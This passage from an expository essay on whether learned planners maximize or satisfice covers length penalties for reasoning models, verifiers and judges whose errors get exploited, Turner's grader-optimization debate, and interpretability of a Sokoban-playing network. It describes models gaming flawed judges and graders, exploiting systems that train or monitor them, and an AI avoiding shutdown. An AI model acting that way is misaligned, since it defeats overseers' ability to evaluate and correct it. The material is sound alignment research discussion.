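reward = 1[correct] − β · L · max(p, 1/K)

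The first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, *p* is the share of *K* attempts that are correct, and β scales the penalty on each token. The penalty per token is therefore nine times as large on a question that the model solves 90% of the time as on one that it solves 10% of the time.

This penalty cut token use by about half with little loss of accuracy. Xiang and colleagues then compared several models of the same size. For each model, they divided the average number of tokens it used on its hardest 30% of problems by the average on its easiest 30%.

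| Model | Hard-to-easy token ratio |
|---|---:|
| Original model, no length penalty | 2.41 |
| Xiang and colleagues' penalty | 5.35 |
| Arora and Zanette's penalty | 4.57 |
| Length limit lowered in stages | 2.81 |
| User sets a maximum length | 1.36 |
| User sets an exact length | 1.01 |

Effort therefore rose with difficulty under both penalties, and more steeply than in the original model. Part of this is built in, since both penalties are smaller per token on hard questions. The comparison is also rough, because the models were trained differently and a 4,096-token cap probably lowered the ratio most for models that write long answers to hard problems, such as the original one.

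These results are weaker evidence about maximizing than Dynamic Thinker's. A longer response may contain more calculation instead of more candidate solutions. A mathematical answer is either right or wrong, so once a model has the right one, more reasoning can only make it more certain. A model that stops checking sooner may have a lower confidence threshold, or it may be maximizing a score that includes a penalty for checking.

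### When computation gets cheaper

The earlier example with normally distributed scores showed that a planner that maximizes its score minus a penalty for computation searches further when the penalty is lowered, while a satisficer with a fixed aspiration level does not. But a trained network can respond to a new penalty only if it can detect the change.

Budd and colleagues' controller takes the penalty on computation as an input and adjusts to it. The metacontroller, Dynamic Thinker and Arora and Zanette's models do not, so the researchers trained a new version for each penalty. If the penalty were removed, the finished versions would go on stopping as they do now unless developers retrained them. Their training rewarded the best balance of score and computation, but the resulting networks may contain only a fixed rule for when to stop.

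An experimenter has to change the penalty for thinking without retraining the network to tell whether it weighs that penalty or follows a fixed stopping rule. Comparing versions trained with different penalties shows only that training responds to the penalty. Developers can also use reasoning that takes less compute to search more outside the network. For example, the 7-billion-parameter DLER model writes several short responses in parallel, with 28% higher accuracy than the DeepSeek model it was compared with.

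## Whether a planner would exploit errors in its own evaluation

If evaluating each plan takes less computation, a planner can compare more plans, but this helps only while high-scoring plans are good. In the earlier example with rare, huge errors, the planner's choices got worse once it compared many more than about 1,000 candidates. Those errors were invented, but researchers have found real ones by searching for the inputs that a network's learned score rates highest.

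### Forcing a learned score to its maximum

A translation network gives a probability to each possible next word, and a translation's score is the product of its words' probabilities. Programs usually choose a translation by beam search, which builds sentences word by word and keeps only the few best partial ones at each step, so it can miss the translation with the highest score. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) describes a search that always finds it. Adding a word never raises the score, so this search can drop any partial translation that scores below the best complete one found so far.

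On a standard English–German test set, beam search with ten partial translations missed the model's top-scoring translation for 57.7% of sentences. Exact search always found it, but for 51.8% of sentences it was empty. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 30.3 with beam search to 2.1 with exact search.

The cause was a bias towards short translations. If each word of a twenty-word translation has a probability of 0.7, the whole translation scores 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. A network that assigns a probability of 0.001 to ending the sentence immediately therefore scores the empty translation higher. Training does little to correct this, because the human translations it uses are not empty, and an error of 0.001 barely increases the training loss on them. Beam search worked well only because it failed to find the translations that the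 network scored highest.

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) found a similar limit for best-of-*n*. One language model wrote solutions to grade-school math problems, and another, the verifier, estimated the probability that each solution was correct. To train the verifier, the researchers generated 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 problems. They labelled a solution correct if its final answer was correct, so solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning were also labelled correct.

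In Cobbe and colleagues' experiments with 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy on new problems rose as the verifier chose among more solutions, up to about 400 per problem, and then fell. They suggest that a larger search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly. They also chose answers by a vote among the top-ranked solutions. With 100 solutions, a vote among the top three to five worked best, and with 3,200, a vote among about the top 30 did.

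Later verifiers have similar problems. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) used verifiers to discard unpromising partial solutions during a search. This beat drawing independent solutions when there were few samples, but did worse as the number of samples grew, because the verifiers sometimes discarded every path to a correct answer. The problem was more severe on hard and unfamiliar questions. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved that best-of-*n* with an imperfect reward model can get worse when *n* is large, and that another selection rule does not get worse with more samples. That rule limits how far the choice can depart from what the language model would usually write.

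In all these systems, programmers supplied the search. The experiments show that a large enough search will find errors in learned scores, but not that a learned planner would look for them. Alex Turner argues that whether a planner looks for these errors depends on what it is trying to achieve.

### Optimizing an evaluation or an outcome

Turner (2022), in *Don’t align agents to evaluations of plans*, criticizes designs in which an actor proposes plans, a grader scores them, and the actor aims to find the plans that score highest. He calls this grader-optimization, and later clarified that the term applies only when the grader's output is the main or only quantity that the actor optimizes. The grader can be a function inside the agent's own head, so his objection applies even if the agent never tampers with a device that issues scores. Rewarding an agent during training is not grader-optimization,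 because reward can shape a network without becoming the network's goal.

Turner's main example is an AI that is supposed to make diamonds. Its designers build a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, and they train the actor to seek the highest estimate. Suppose the grader is a group of people who think about each plan for 5,000 years. He expects that, among all possible plans, some long sequence of actions would impair their thinking and lead them to write down a huge number.

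A simpler grader might predict the state of the world in 100 years and count the diamonds in it. An actor looking for a high estimate could then make diamonds that last only until the count, exploit a mistake in the prediction, or make something that the grader miscounts as diamonds. Giving the grader a humanlike concept of diamonds would not help, because the highest-scoring plan would produce whatever objects activated that concept most strongly.

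Turner doesn't expect better graders to stop planners from exploiting errors in their evaluations. He is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident that this holds even if the grader is somewhat smarter. He also doubts that satisficing would help much. A planner that chose at random among plans above a high threshold might still choose a disastrous one. If the scores had an upper limit, some good plans would probably reach it, but he expects many bad ones would too.

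A planner can use evaluations without being a grader-optimizer. Someone who wants a fun day with his brother might think of five plans and use his own ratings to choose the one that sounds most fun. He would be a grader-optimizer if his only goal were instead to find and carry out the plan he would rate as most fun. A plan that distorted his judgement could then serve that goal better than a plan that led to a fun day.

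Turner also imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school, and considers two ways the boy might turn out. In one, he cares only about what his mother would rate as hard work, so he uses a model of her judgement and chooses the plan it rates highest. At first he does work hard, but as he gets smarter, he finds flaws in the model. For instance, his mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so plans that keep the boy near the teacher get slightly higher ratings. Eventually he might find that writing strange symbols on a blackboard while tilting his head gets a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9.

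If the boy instead values hard work itself, he uses his predictions differently. In Turner's example, his friends at school are talking about a video game one morning, and he predicts that if he stays with them, he will daydream in math class and learn less. He realizes that the conversation is the problem and gets away from it by asking one of the friends about a homework problem. His concern for hard work guides each step, but he never searches for the plan that he would later rate as involving the most hard work.

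The two versions of the boy have different internal evaluations but may maximize them equally hard. One scores plans by a predicted rating and the other by predicted work. Turner sketches a diamond-making planner that works by local improvement. It starts with an empty plan, generates five possible changes, adopts one that raises the predicted number of diamonds, and repeats until it can't find an improvement.

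Rohin Shah objected that this loop looks like grader-optimization, since its only purpose seems to be finding changes that score well. Turner replied that the planner would be a grader-optimizer if it scored plans by how highly it would rate them, instead of by how many diamonds it expected them to produce. He added that such a planner would also propose different plans, just as an animal-welfare activist and a businessman both think of different plans and score them differently because they have learned from different experiences.

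### Evaluating the search itself

A planner that cares about diamonds can still overrate a plan by accident. Turner claims that it would avoid looking for plans it would overrate, because it can predict that searching for them leads to fewer diamonds. This requires a planner that evaluates methods of planning as well as plans. Charles Foster, another participant in the discussion, said that an exhaustive planner predicts the result of carrying out each plan, but never the result of choosing plans by exhaustive search. If it did, it would expect the search to end in a plan it overrates, and it would use another method.

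This can be written in the notation of the optimizer's curse. Let *S(x)* be the score of plan *x*, *V(x)* the number of diamonds the plan would really produce, and *x_m* the plan that search method *m* ends up choosing. The planner should choose the method with the highest

E[ V(x_m) ]

and not the one with the highest E[S(x_m)]. In the example with rare, huge errors, a planner that knew how its errors were distributed would therefore choose from 1,000 plans and not from 100,000, even if computation were free. To an observer it might seem to settle for a good enough plan, although it would be maximizing the expected result of its search.

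The planner can avoid exploiting errors in its evaluation only if it can predict where the evaluation is likely to be wrong. Vivek Hebbar proposed that the evaluation could be an approximation of some ideal measure of value. It would then give a low rating to the plan "search widely and take whatever I rate highest", because it would predict a poor result by the ideal measure. Turner thinks the ideal measure is unnecessary, because a person's values are a large collection of influences that apply in different situations, with no single function behind them.

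Existing planning networks offer little evidence for either view. The metacontroller and Dynamic Thinker learned when to stop searching, but neither experiment tested whether the system predicted errors in its own evaluation. A network whose candidate plans are all routes across a grid may be unable to represent a choice between search methods.

### Which errors the planner has reason to avoid

Shah accepted that a system that searches many plans for the highest predicted goodness will tend to choose plans it overestimates, but he disputed that instilling values directly avoids the underlying problem. He argued that any AI that achieves difficult things must select strongly among plans, so a small mistake in what it selects for can have large effects. For example, a mother might accidentally raise a boy who values challenging work and enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades get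 worse.

The diamond-making AI could go wrong in the same way. If its trainers mistake pictures of diamonds for diamonds and reward it for producing them, it may learn to value the pictures. If they reward it while it is thinking about pretty, transparent rocks, it may later fill the universe with clear quartz. Such an AI would be good at getting something its designers did not want, but it would not be trying to fool itself.

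Turner replied that values do not have to be perfect. One person might be obsessed with pink diamonds and another with white ones, but Turner expects that both would still make diamonds if they became superintelligent. Someone who loves candy would still seek it after losing one small habit, such as salivating on hearing the word "candy". Shah answered that he was concerned about values that point to the wrong thing, not values with a piece missing.

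In a related objection, Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, argued that Turner's design seems free of conflict only because the analysis leaves out the programmer. Suppose a programmer wants diamonds and the AI's concept of a diamond differs slightly from the programmer's. The programmer would say that the AI had exploited an error, while the AI would regard its plan as a clever way to make many diamonds. Byrnes also thought that Turner's criticisms applied mainly to simple graders that never change, and that a grader could learn to reject suspicious plans.

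An example from a forum thread, *do the safety properties of powerful ai systems need to be*, separates two kinds of error. An agent wants a million dollars. It could alter its own mind so that it believed it had the money, but it rejects this plan because it predicts that it would still have no money. It could also print counterfeit bills. If training has taught its evaluation to rate counterfeits as highly as real bills, it will be satisfied with this plan, even if it predicts the consequences more accurately.

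Turner's argument works for errors that the planner would recognize as errors, such as a wrong prediction of how many diamonds a mine will yield. The planner has a reason to avoid search methods that favour such errors, because they bring it less of what it values. But if its evaluation counts clear quartz as diamond, it has no such reason to avoid quartz. The difference *S* − *V* can be zero by the planner's standard and very large by the designers', so a planner could reject every method that it expected to fool it and still pursue something the designers didn't want.

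Some cases fall in between. Shah imagined an AI with many diamond factories that discovers it can save energy by allowing more impurities. It would have to decide how impure a diamond can be, and the savings would give it a reason to loosen its concept of a diamond. A defender of Turner's view replied that an AI devoted to diamonds would notice this threat to its concept and look for savings that didn't depend on an ambiguous case. He guessed, with low confidence, that it would tolerate about as much impurity as there was in the diamonds it had learned from. This would keep the planner close to its original concept, but wouldn't correct a concept that was wrong from the start.

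### Whether planners can give up strong search

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, took Turner to be recommending that people not build systems that search for high-scoring plans. He thought this might be acceptable if planning was not useful, or if everyone could be persuaded to avoid it and networks did not learn to plan on their own. Otherwise, researchers would need a way to get the benefits of planning without the danger. The second case is ruled out if training produces learned planners.

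Wei Dai added that an AI that didn't try to take the highest-scoring plan would lose a fair competition to one that did. Turner called this backwards in a reply that he reprinted in *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*. He argued that a planner that searches all possible plans has to spend effort finding plans that could fool it, and then more effort making sure they don't. He expects a planner that rules out large parts of the search space to use its resources better.

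Dai asked whether such a planner would still choose the highest-scoring plan from those that remained. Turner thought this description misleading, because most of the planner's work is generating a few plans and deciding what to think about next. But Shah's point about how those plans were generated shows that strong selection can happen before any plans are compared. So the disagreement is partly about whether that earlier selection counts as maximizing.

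Dai also objected that people already plan roughly the way Turner recommends, and they still join cults and adopt harmful ideologies. Turner answered that in most of these cases other people had designed the ideas to be persuasive. Dai replied that many such ideas came from people sincerely trying to answer hard questions. Turner said this made him think dangerous ideas were more common than he had assumed, but did not affect his original point about planners built to search for the highest score. Dai then suggested that an AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as that society does, which would give it as many chances to reach a dangerous idea.

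Jacob Cannell, another commenter, argued that exact maximizing is a poor model of any practical planner. Estimates of the distant future are so uncertain, in his view, that always picking the highest one mostly selects noise, so he expects planners to use softer rules that spread their choices across plans with similar scores. Dai questioned how much this would change, because a soft rule will still avoid shutdown almost every time if the AI estimates that avoiding it is vastly better than allowing it. Softer selection reduces the effect of small errors, but not of errors large enough to make one plan score far above the others.

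### Which errors training corrects

Gradient descent removes some errors from the internal evaluation. If a planner overrates a plan during training and carries it out, it receives less reward than a better plan would have brought, and training makes the same choice less likely. Training corrects underestimates less often, because the planner rarely tries the plans it underrates. On training tasks, therefore, training is most likely to correct the same overestimates that a maximizer exploits.

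Training can't correct an error that the planner never encounters. Suppose one plan in 10 billion has a flaw that gives it the highest possible score. A planner that compares ten plans on each of a million training tasks scores 10 million plans, so it has a 0.1% chance of ever scoring a flawed one. If developers then let it compare 10,000 plans per task, it will score 10 billion plans over its next million tasks, and the chance that it chooses a flawed plan at least once rises to 63%.

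If one plan in 44 meets a satisficer's aspiration level, the satisficer would stop after 44 plans on average, however large its budget. Its chance of encountering the flaw over the same million tasks would be about 0.4%. This advantage depends on the proposal process still drawing plans from the same distribution. If the process began to favour flawed plans, the satisficer would accept them too.

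New surroundings can expose errors even if the amount of search stays the same. In the forum thread, one participant imagines an AI whose evaluation gives high scores both to diamonds and to "liemonds", fakes that are much easier to make in bulk. The training environment allows one type of liemond, and the AI learns not to make it. After deployment, it becomes possible to make another type that training never penalized.

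Training may also correct a bad choice without making the planner less inclined to look for flaws in its evaluation. The participant describes an agent with an action network that suggests actions and a separate value network that scores their outcomes. Suppose the action network finds a flaw in the value network about every 100 training steps, and the resulting high score reinforces its habit of trying strange plans. People then label the result as bad, and the value network learns to score it correctly over about 50 steps. But the labels don't directly change the action network, and the next flaw it finds reinforces the habit again.

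Another participant expected the habit to fade, because it gains nothing overall while the parts of the network that make real diamonds keep earning reward. They argued that an agent that learns about geology or visits jewellery stores will mostly encounter real diamonds, and that nothing in its training gives it reason to investigate liemonds. The first participant replied that a planner with a good model of the world would discover liemonds anyway if they were an obvious way to raise its score. Neither cited an experiment, and the numbers in the example are only illustrative.

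The argument about separate networks doesn't apply directly to a planner trained as a whole. When such a planner chooses an overrated plan, gradient descent might lower the plan's score, make the network less likely to propose it, or change the stopping rule so that the search ends before the plan comes up. Any of these changes could earn the same reward on the training tasks. But if the score stays wrong, a larger search or a different set of proposals could lead the planner to choose the plan again.

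The training reward can contain errors too, and then training strengthens the behaviour that exploits them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied language models that judge whether an answer matches a reference solution. These judges often accepted responses that contained only a colon or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:". The researchers found the problem after a model in training learned to write little more than such openings, because the judge rewarded them. An internal evaluation that accurately predicted this reward would have rated the empty openings highly, and training would not have corrected that rating.

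*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from FAR AI, describes when one AI system is likely to exploit another that helps train or monitor it. The risk is higher if the helper's output serves directly as the training signal, or if the main system understands its own situation. More computing power also makes an exploit easier to find. The risk is lower if the main system's goal hardly depends on the helper's output, as when the helper only inspects a network for signs of mesa-optimization. An internal evaluation is more exposed than most helpers in one respect, since every plan the planner chooses has to score well on it.

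Researchers could test whether training has corrected a planner's evaluation or only the plans it proposes by inserting plans into its memory, as Taufeeque and colleagues did with the Sokoban network. They would first train the planner on tasks where a certain kind of plan looks good but earns little reward, until it stopped choosing such plans. They would then insert one of these plans alongside a sound one, varying their order. If the planner still chose the sound plan, it would probably have learned a better evaluation, but if it carried out the bad plan, it would have learned only not to propose it.

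## How a Sokoban network chooses between plans

To insert a plan into a network's memory, researchers have to know where and how the network stores plans. They know this in some detail for the Sokoban network. They have traced how it builds routes, how it drops the ones that fail and how one route displaces another, so they can check which quantity determines its choices.

### The game and the network

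A Sokoban level is a ten-by-ten grid with walls around the edge. The player moves up, down, left or right and has to push four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box or push two at once, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable.

The network earns 10 for solving a level and 1 for each box it puts on a target. It loses 1 for each box it takes off a target and 0.1 for every step. Solving a four-box level in 30 steps, the median solution length in the training levels, therefore earns 10 + 4 − 3 = 11. Failing to finish forfeits at least 10, so training rewards solving the level far more than solving it quickly.

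*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced this type of network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). It has three layers and runs them three times before each move, for nine rounds of computation. It also keeps its activations from one move to the next, so it can keep developing a plan it began earlier. Each layer has 32 channels, or grids of activations, and the whole network has about 1.29 million parameters. It has no built-in search procedure or model of the game. The 2019 paper used a step penalty of 0.01, while the later studies used 0.1.

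Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. Their network solved 99% of ordinary test levels after a billion training steps. It had trained on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. It also solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels when they forced it to stand still for up to ten steps at the start. They had selected those levels because a weaker network failed each one ten times in a row. These results suggest that the network computes a plan as it plays, but they don't show how it chooses one, because a maximizer and a satisficer could both behave this way.

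Bush and colleagues used probes to read the plan of a separately trained DRC from its activations. Over five idle steps, which amount to fifteen rounds of computation, the plan became steadily more accurate. In some levels, the network first planned an obvious route, then replaced it with a longer one when the obvious route turned out to be blocked. In others, it changed which box it would push to which target. Bush and colleagues took these revisions as evidence that the network evaluates its plans, but they did not find the quantity behind that evaluation.

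### How the network stores a route

Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) found that they could read plans from individual channels without probes. They call these path channels. Each of the simplest ones stands for a direction, and a strong activation at a square means that a box on that square will move in that direction. To store "down, down, right, right", the network activates a "down" channel at the first two squares of the route and a "right" channel at the next two.

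Of the network's 96 channels, 20 represent box movements, 10 represent player movements, and 29 combine several directions. To check these labels, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the channels during 10,000 moves, trying to change the network's action. This worked 86% of the time for the box channels but only 53% for the player channels, partly because the player channels matter only when the player is not pushing a box.

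Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover moves ten to fifty steps ahead. The network needs both kinds when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. It keeps the second crossing in a long-term channel until the first box has passed, then copies it to a short-term one.

### Growing routes and pruning them

The network builds routes with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies at every square to compute new activations from those nearby. Some kernels respond to boxes and targets and activate the squares beside them. Others extend existing route segments. For example, if the "right" channel is active at one square, an extension kernel activates it at the next square to the right. The network extends segments forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and a route is complete when a segment from a box meets one from a target.

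Separate kernels let a route turn a corner. They have smaller weights than the kernels that extend it in a straight line, so a route usually turns only when it can't continue straight.

Walls produce negative activations, and the same kernels that extend a route also carry these negative values back along it. In a 20-by-20 level that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, the network was extending a route backwards from a target and reached a junction where it could continue upwards or turn. The straight extension was stronger, so the route went up, hit a wall, turned and hit another wall. Negative activation then spread back towards the junction and weakened the upward route until the alternative, which led to the box, took over. When the researchers made the negative values at the second wall positive, the network kept the upward route and planned to push the box through the wall.

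They repeated this edit in 512 levels, wherever a planned move had suddenly faded next to a square with negative activation. The edit stopped the move from fading in 85% of cases in long-term channels, but in only 49% in short-term channels. The rate was probably lower in short-term channels because negative values there also serve other purposes, such as letting one direction suppress another.

This pruning is a form of evaluation, because the network drops a route in response to where it leads. But it is coarse. Only blocked routes get a negative signal, so pruning doesn't distinguish an open route of seven squares from one of thirteen.

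### How one route suppresses another

Suppose a box can reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes are open and equally long, so "down" and "right" both become active at the square where the box stands. The network chooses between them through what Taufeeque and colleagues call a winner-takes-all mechanism. Each short-term direction channel strengthens itself and weakens the others at the same square, so a small lead grows until only one direction remains active.

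A simplified version with two directions shows why the lead grows. Let *a* and *b* be their activations, *s* the strength with which each reinforces itself and *u* the strength with which it inhibits the other. After one round,

a′ = s·a − u·b

b′ = s·b − u·a

Subtracting the second line from the first gives a′ − b′ = (s + u)(a − b), and adding them gives a′ + b′ = (s − u)(a + b). If *s* is 1.2 and *u* is 0.3, the difference grows by half in every round and the sum shrinks by a tenth. If the two directions start at 0.52 and 0.50, the weaker one falls below zero in the eighth round. These numbers are only illustrative, and the real network also squashes its activations into a limited range.

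The result only approximates an argmax, because the weights are not symmetrical. "Down" reinforces itself more than "right" does, for example, so it wins when the two start equal. Taufeeque and colleagues tested the mechanism by setting the weights between the two channels to zero, after which both routes stayed active.

The mechanism appeared early in training, after about 19 million of 2 billion steps. Taufeeque and colleagues also found it in four other networks of the same design that they trained from different random starts.

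### The race between a long route and a short one

The network usually takes the shortest route, but Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that it was choosing the first route to connect the box to its target. Routes grow only a few squares at a time, so a shorter one normally connects sooner. Breadth-first search, a standard pathfinding method, finds shortest routes in a similar way. It explores every square one step from the start, then every square two steps away, and so on. The first route to reach the goal is therefore the shortest, although the program never compares the lengths of complete routes.

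To separate the effect of a route's length from the effect of how quickly the network completes it, the researchers had to give the longer route a head start. In the level with routes of thirteen and seven squares, they planted both routes in the network's starting activations, leaving two squares out of each. Both routes reached the target, and the network took the longer one. When they left three squares out of the longer route and two out of the shorter, the network took the shorter one.

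If the network had compared lengths, it would have chosen the shorter, seven-square route both times. Speed explains the second result, in which the shorter route had less left to build, but not the first, in which neither route had a speed advantage. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the first result to activation strength, because the kernels that extend straight lines gave the longer route a higher activation when it reached the target. Both results therefore fit a network that follows the route with the strongest activation at the moment. When the network builds its routes from nothing, that is usually the route that connects first.

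### Which quantity the network maximizes

If the internal evaluation is the activation of each direction at the box's square, the network is close to a maximizer. It compares the directions available at that moment and picks the strongest. But it doesn't keep looking for a route with a higher activation, as a global maximizer would. Once a valid route is stronger than the others, the network suppresses the alternatives, including routes it is still building.

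Judged by whole routes, the network looks more like a satisficer, because it takes the first complete one and activation strength only breaks ties.

The network is neither a maximizer nor a satisficer when judged by route length or by the training reward that depends on it. It has no threshold for an acceptable length, and in the planted level it took a route that would give it 0.6 less reward. On ordinary levels, it still comes close to maximizing reward, because the way it builds routes favours short ones. Whether the network counts as a maximizer or a satisficer therefore depends on which quantity is meant.

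Length may still affect activation. On boards much larger than those used in training, Taufeeque and colleagues found that activations fade as a route grows, and that the network could not extend routes beyond about 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the kernels that maintain its memory by 1.2 let routes grow further, and the network then solved a 40-by-40 level it had failed before. If activations also fade slightly on ordinary boards, a long route would be at a disadvantage even if it connected at the same time as a short one. The planted level can't test this, because the researchers supplied most of both routes, so the longer one could not fade as it grew.

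It is also unclear how firmly the network commits to a route once it has chosen one. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) edited the network's activations to steer it along a roundabout route through an almost empty level for four steps. When they stopped editing, it took a shorter route the rest of the way. A planner that stopped searching as soon as it had a workable plan should have kept to the roundabout route. However, the edits changed activations only at the targeted square, so the shorter route may have remained in the network's memory.

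In another level from the 2024 study, the player had two equally good paths around an obstacle. It took three steps to the right, returned to its starting point and then went left, wasting six steps, or 0.6 of reward. A planner that committed to its first acceptable path would not have turned back. Nor would one that correctly compared the remaining lengths of both paths, since the path on the right was shorter after three steps. The behaviour makes more sense if one of two competing activations overtook the other after the player had begun to move.

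Researchers could test the stopping rule directly by planting a complete thirteen-square route and a seven-square route missing two squares. If the network switched to the shorter route when it connected, it would have kept searching after it had an acceptable plan. To test the role of activation strength, researchers could let the longer route connect first but weaken its activation. The network's choice would then depend on whether it takes the first complete route or the strongest one.

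### Pacing before the first push

The winner-takes-all mechanism explains which route wins, but the network can also influence how long it computes before it commits to one. In the 2024 study, the player sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box. Each step of this reduces the reward by 0.1 and brings the level no closer to a solution. Taufeeque and colleagues counted 13,702 such cycles on medium-difficulty levels, most of which began within the first five steps. They call this pacing and argue that it gives the network time to improve its plan before it makes a push that it can't undo.

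If so, the plan should be worse than usual when a cycle begins and should improve faster during it. The researchers compared steps inside cycles with steps at the same point in other levels. They used a probe to read the plan and measured its quality by F1, a score from 0% to 100% that is lowered by both missed moves and false predictions.

| Plan on hard levels | In cycles | Outside cycles |
|---|---:|---:|
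| F1 at the start | 51% | 68% |
| Average change in F1 per step | +0.96 points | +0.60 points |
| Average growth of the plan per step | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

The plan therefore improved about 60% faster during cycles. The two groups overlapped, though, and some cycles are probably accidents.

Stronger evidence comes from other ways of giving the network time to compute. When Taufeeque and colleagues showed it the starting position for six extra steps before letting it move, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. They also made it stand still for the same number of steps when it was about to begin a cycle. In at least 60% of levels, it then spent 30 or more steps following the path it would have taken after the cycle.

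The original network could not choose to stand still. The researchers therefore trained new networks with an idle action that carried a penalty of 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1, while the penalty for moving stayed at 0.1. The networks idled more often when the penalty for it was smaller. The total time they spent in cycles, including idling, stayed about the same or fell slightly. Pacing thus seems to be mostly a way to wait, since the networks switched to idling when it had a smaller penalty.

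Halving the penalty for idling did not make the network wait more. A fixed standard for when it is "ready to move" would produce this result, but as in Wang's knapsack tasks, so could a maximizer if success is worth far more than a few steps. The comparison is also between separate networks, because each penalty required a new one.

The rewards suggest why the network paces selectively. On levels like those used in training, six extra thinking steps raise the share of levels solved from 99.3% to 99.7%. That adds about 0.04 per level in completion rewards, while pacing for six steps reduces reward by 0.6. Even on medium levels, where the share rises from 76.6% to 81.3%, the gain is only about 0.47. These figures leave out the rewards for individual boxes and any steps that a better plan saves. Still, pacing on every level would probably reduce total reward, while pacing only when the plan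 is poor could increase it.

The network doesn't seem to store whether it is waiting. A probe for whether it was in a cycle reached an F1 of 31%, compared with 13% for always guessing yes. The player may simply pace until a push becomes strong enough to be chosen, though the study doesn't test this.

### What extra thinking changes

Extra thinking helps mainly by preventing early mistakes. In the levels that the network solved only with six thinking steps, it put its first box on a target about four steps too soon without them. In one example, it pushed a box to a target in a way that blocked a second box's path. With more time to think, it moved a different box first and solved the level.

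Extra thinking steps do not help on every level. With six thinking steps, the network solved 6.9% of medium levels that it had previously failed, but failed 2.2% that it had previously solved. Beyond 16 thinking steps, the overall gain shrinks slightly. The network solves one level from a public collection with up to 16 thinking steps but fails it with 32 or more.

Unlike a best-of-*n* planner, the Sokoban network has no known mechanism for storing the best plan it has found so far. It keeps updating the same channels, so a later round can overwrite a good route. Longer search therefore does not necessarily bring the network closer to maximizing anything, including its own evaluation.

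The network can also fail to settle on a workable plan. In one training level, it pushes a box onto a target, removes it to make room for a second box, and repeats this swap indefinitely. Each swap earns 1 and loses 1, so the step penalties leave the network with a net loss. Such cases are rare, but they show that choosing well between routes for one box doesn't guarantee a good plan for the whole level.

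### Whether this counts as search

The two studies seem to disagree about what kind of planner the network is. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several full or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the plan with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not do this. They had seen it replace one plan with another but had not found it holding several at once, and they knew of no mechanism for choosing between plans.

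The researchers had also looked for a value attached to each plan. A probe that used activations from the whole board explained 98% to nearly 100% of the variation in the value head's output, but probably just by counting squares. Probes that used activations from one square at a time did worse, and the researchers saw no sign that these probes were picking up the values of different plans. The number of thinking steps a level required also didn't track the number of positions A* had to examine to solve it.

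In their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, and that it shows mesa-optimizers that act as agents exist. The conclusion changed largely because they could now see two routes active at the same time and had found the inhibition that selects one of them. They compare path activations to a Q function, which rates actions in a given state, because targets send positive signals along a route and obstacles send negative ones.

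These findings answer part of the earlier doubt by showing that the network holds competing plans and selects between them. Neither paper found a separate score for a whole plan. The same activation that records a move also determines whether it survives, so researchers cannot separate the plan from its evaluation. In the conference slides *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues accordingly say the network has "sort of a value function", but still call it a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer.

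Whether the network meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition depends on whether activation strength counts as an explicitly represented objective. It arguably does, since activation strength ranks the options and changing it changes the choice. But that objective concerns which move to make at a square, while the preference for short solutions comes from how fast routes grow. Someone who read only the activations would miss that preference, although it shapes most of what the network does.

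### How much of the network this explains

The reverse-engineering is incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, although these seem to matter little. They also can't explain what determines which box the network pushes next, or why it sometimes moves one box partway, pushes another and then returns to the first. Moving the player by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can change the chosen plan for no apparent reason. The account of how routes compete therefore covers one kind of choice, and the network may use another rule to order its boxes.

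The evidence on route length is even narrower, because it comes from one constructed level and a starting state that the researchers set. That state may never occur in normal play, where a thirteen-square route would rarely be as close to completion as a seven-square one. The four additional networks had similar path channels and kernels, but the paper reports the longer-path test only for the original network.

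Networks without recurrence can also form plans in Sokoban. The 2024 study trained one, a ResNet, and could read future box movements from it about as accurately as from the DRC. The ResNet computes its plan from scratch at every move, improving it from layer to layer, so it can't gain planning time by pacing. The study did not establish how the ResNet chooses between routes.

The DRC's rule may result largely from its design. Its kernels pass information between neighbouring squares, so a longer route normally takes more rounds to build, and a race between routes favours the shorter one. In a transformer, any position can draw on information from any other within a single layer, so the speed at which information spreads would not give a transformer that learned to plan the same preference for short plans. It might have to compare its options in some other way.

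## A chess network that passes over moves it rates higher

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine whose network is a transformer, so, unlike the Sokoban network, it has no built-in reason to favour short lines of play. Researchers took several thousand chess puzzles in which the network passed over the correct move and used its value head to compare that move with the one it chose. The value head usually rated the position after the correct move higher. This looks like settling for less than the best option only if the network uses those ratings to choose its moves.

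### What the two heads learn

Leela treats the board's 64 squares much as a language model treats tokens, and passes them through 15 layers. Like AlphaZero, it has a policy head and a value head, but its value head gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss.

Training also follows AlphaZero's: the value head learns to predict the results of self-play games, and the policy head learns to imitate the tree search. If the search made *N* visits from a position and *N(m)* of them went to move *m*, training adjusts the policy π to minimize

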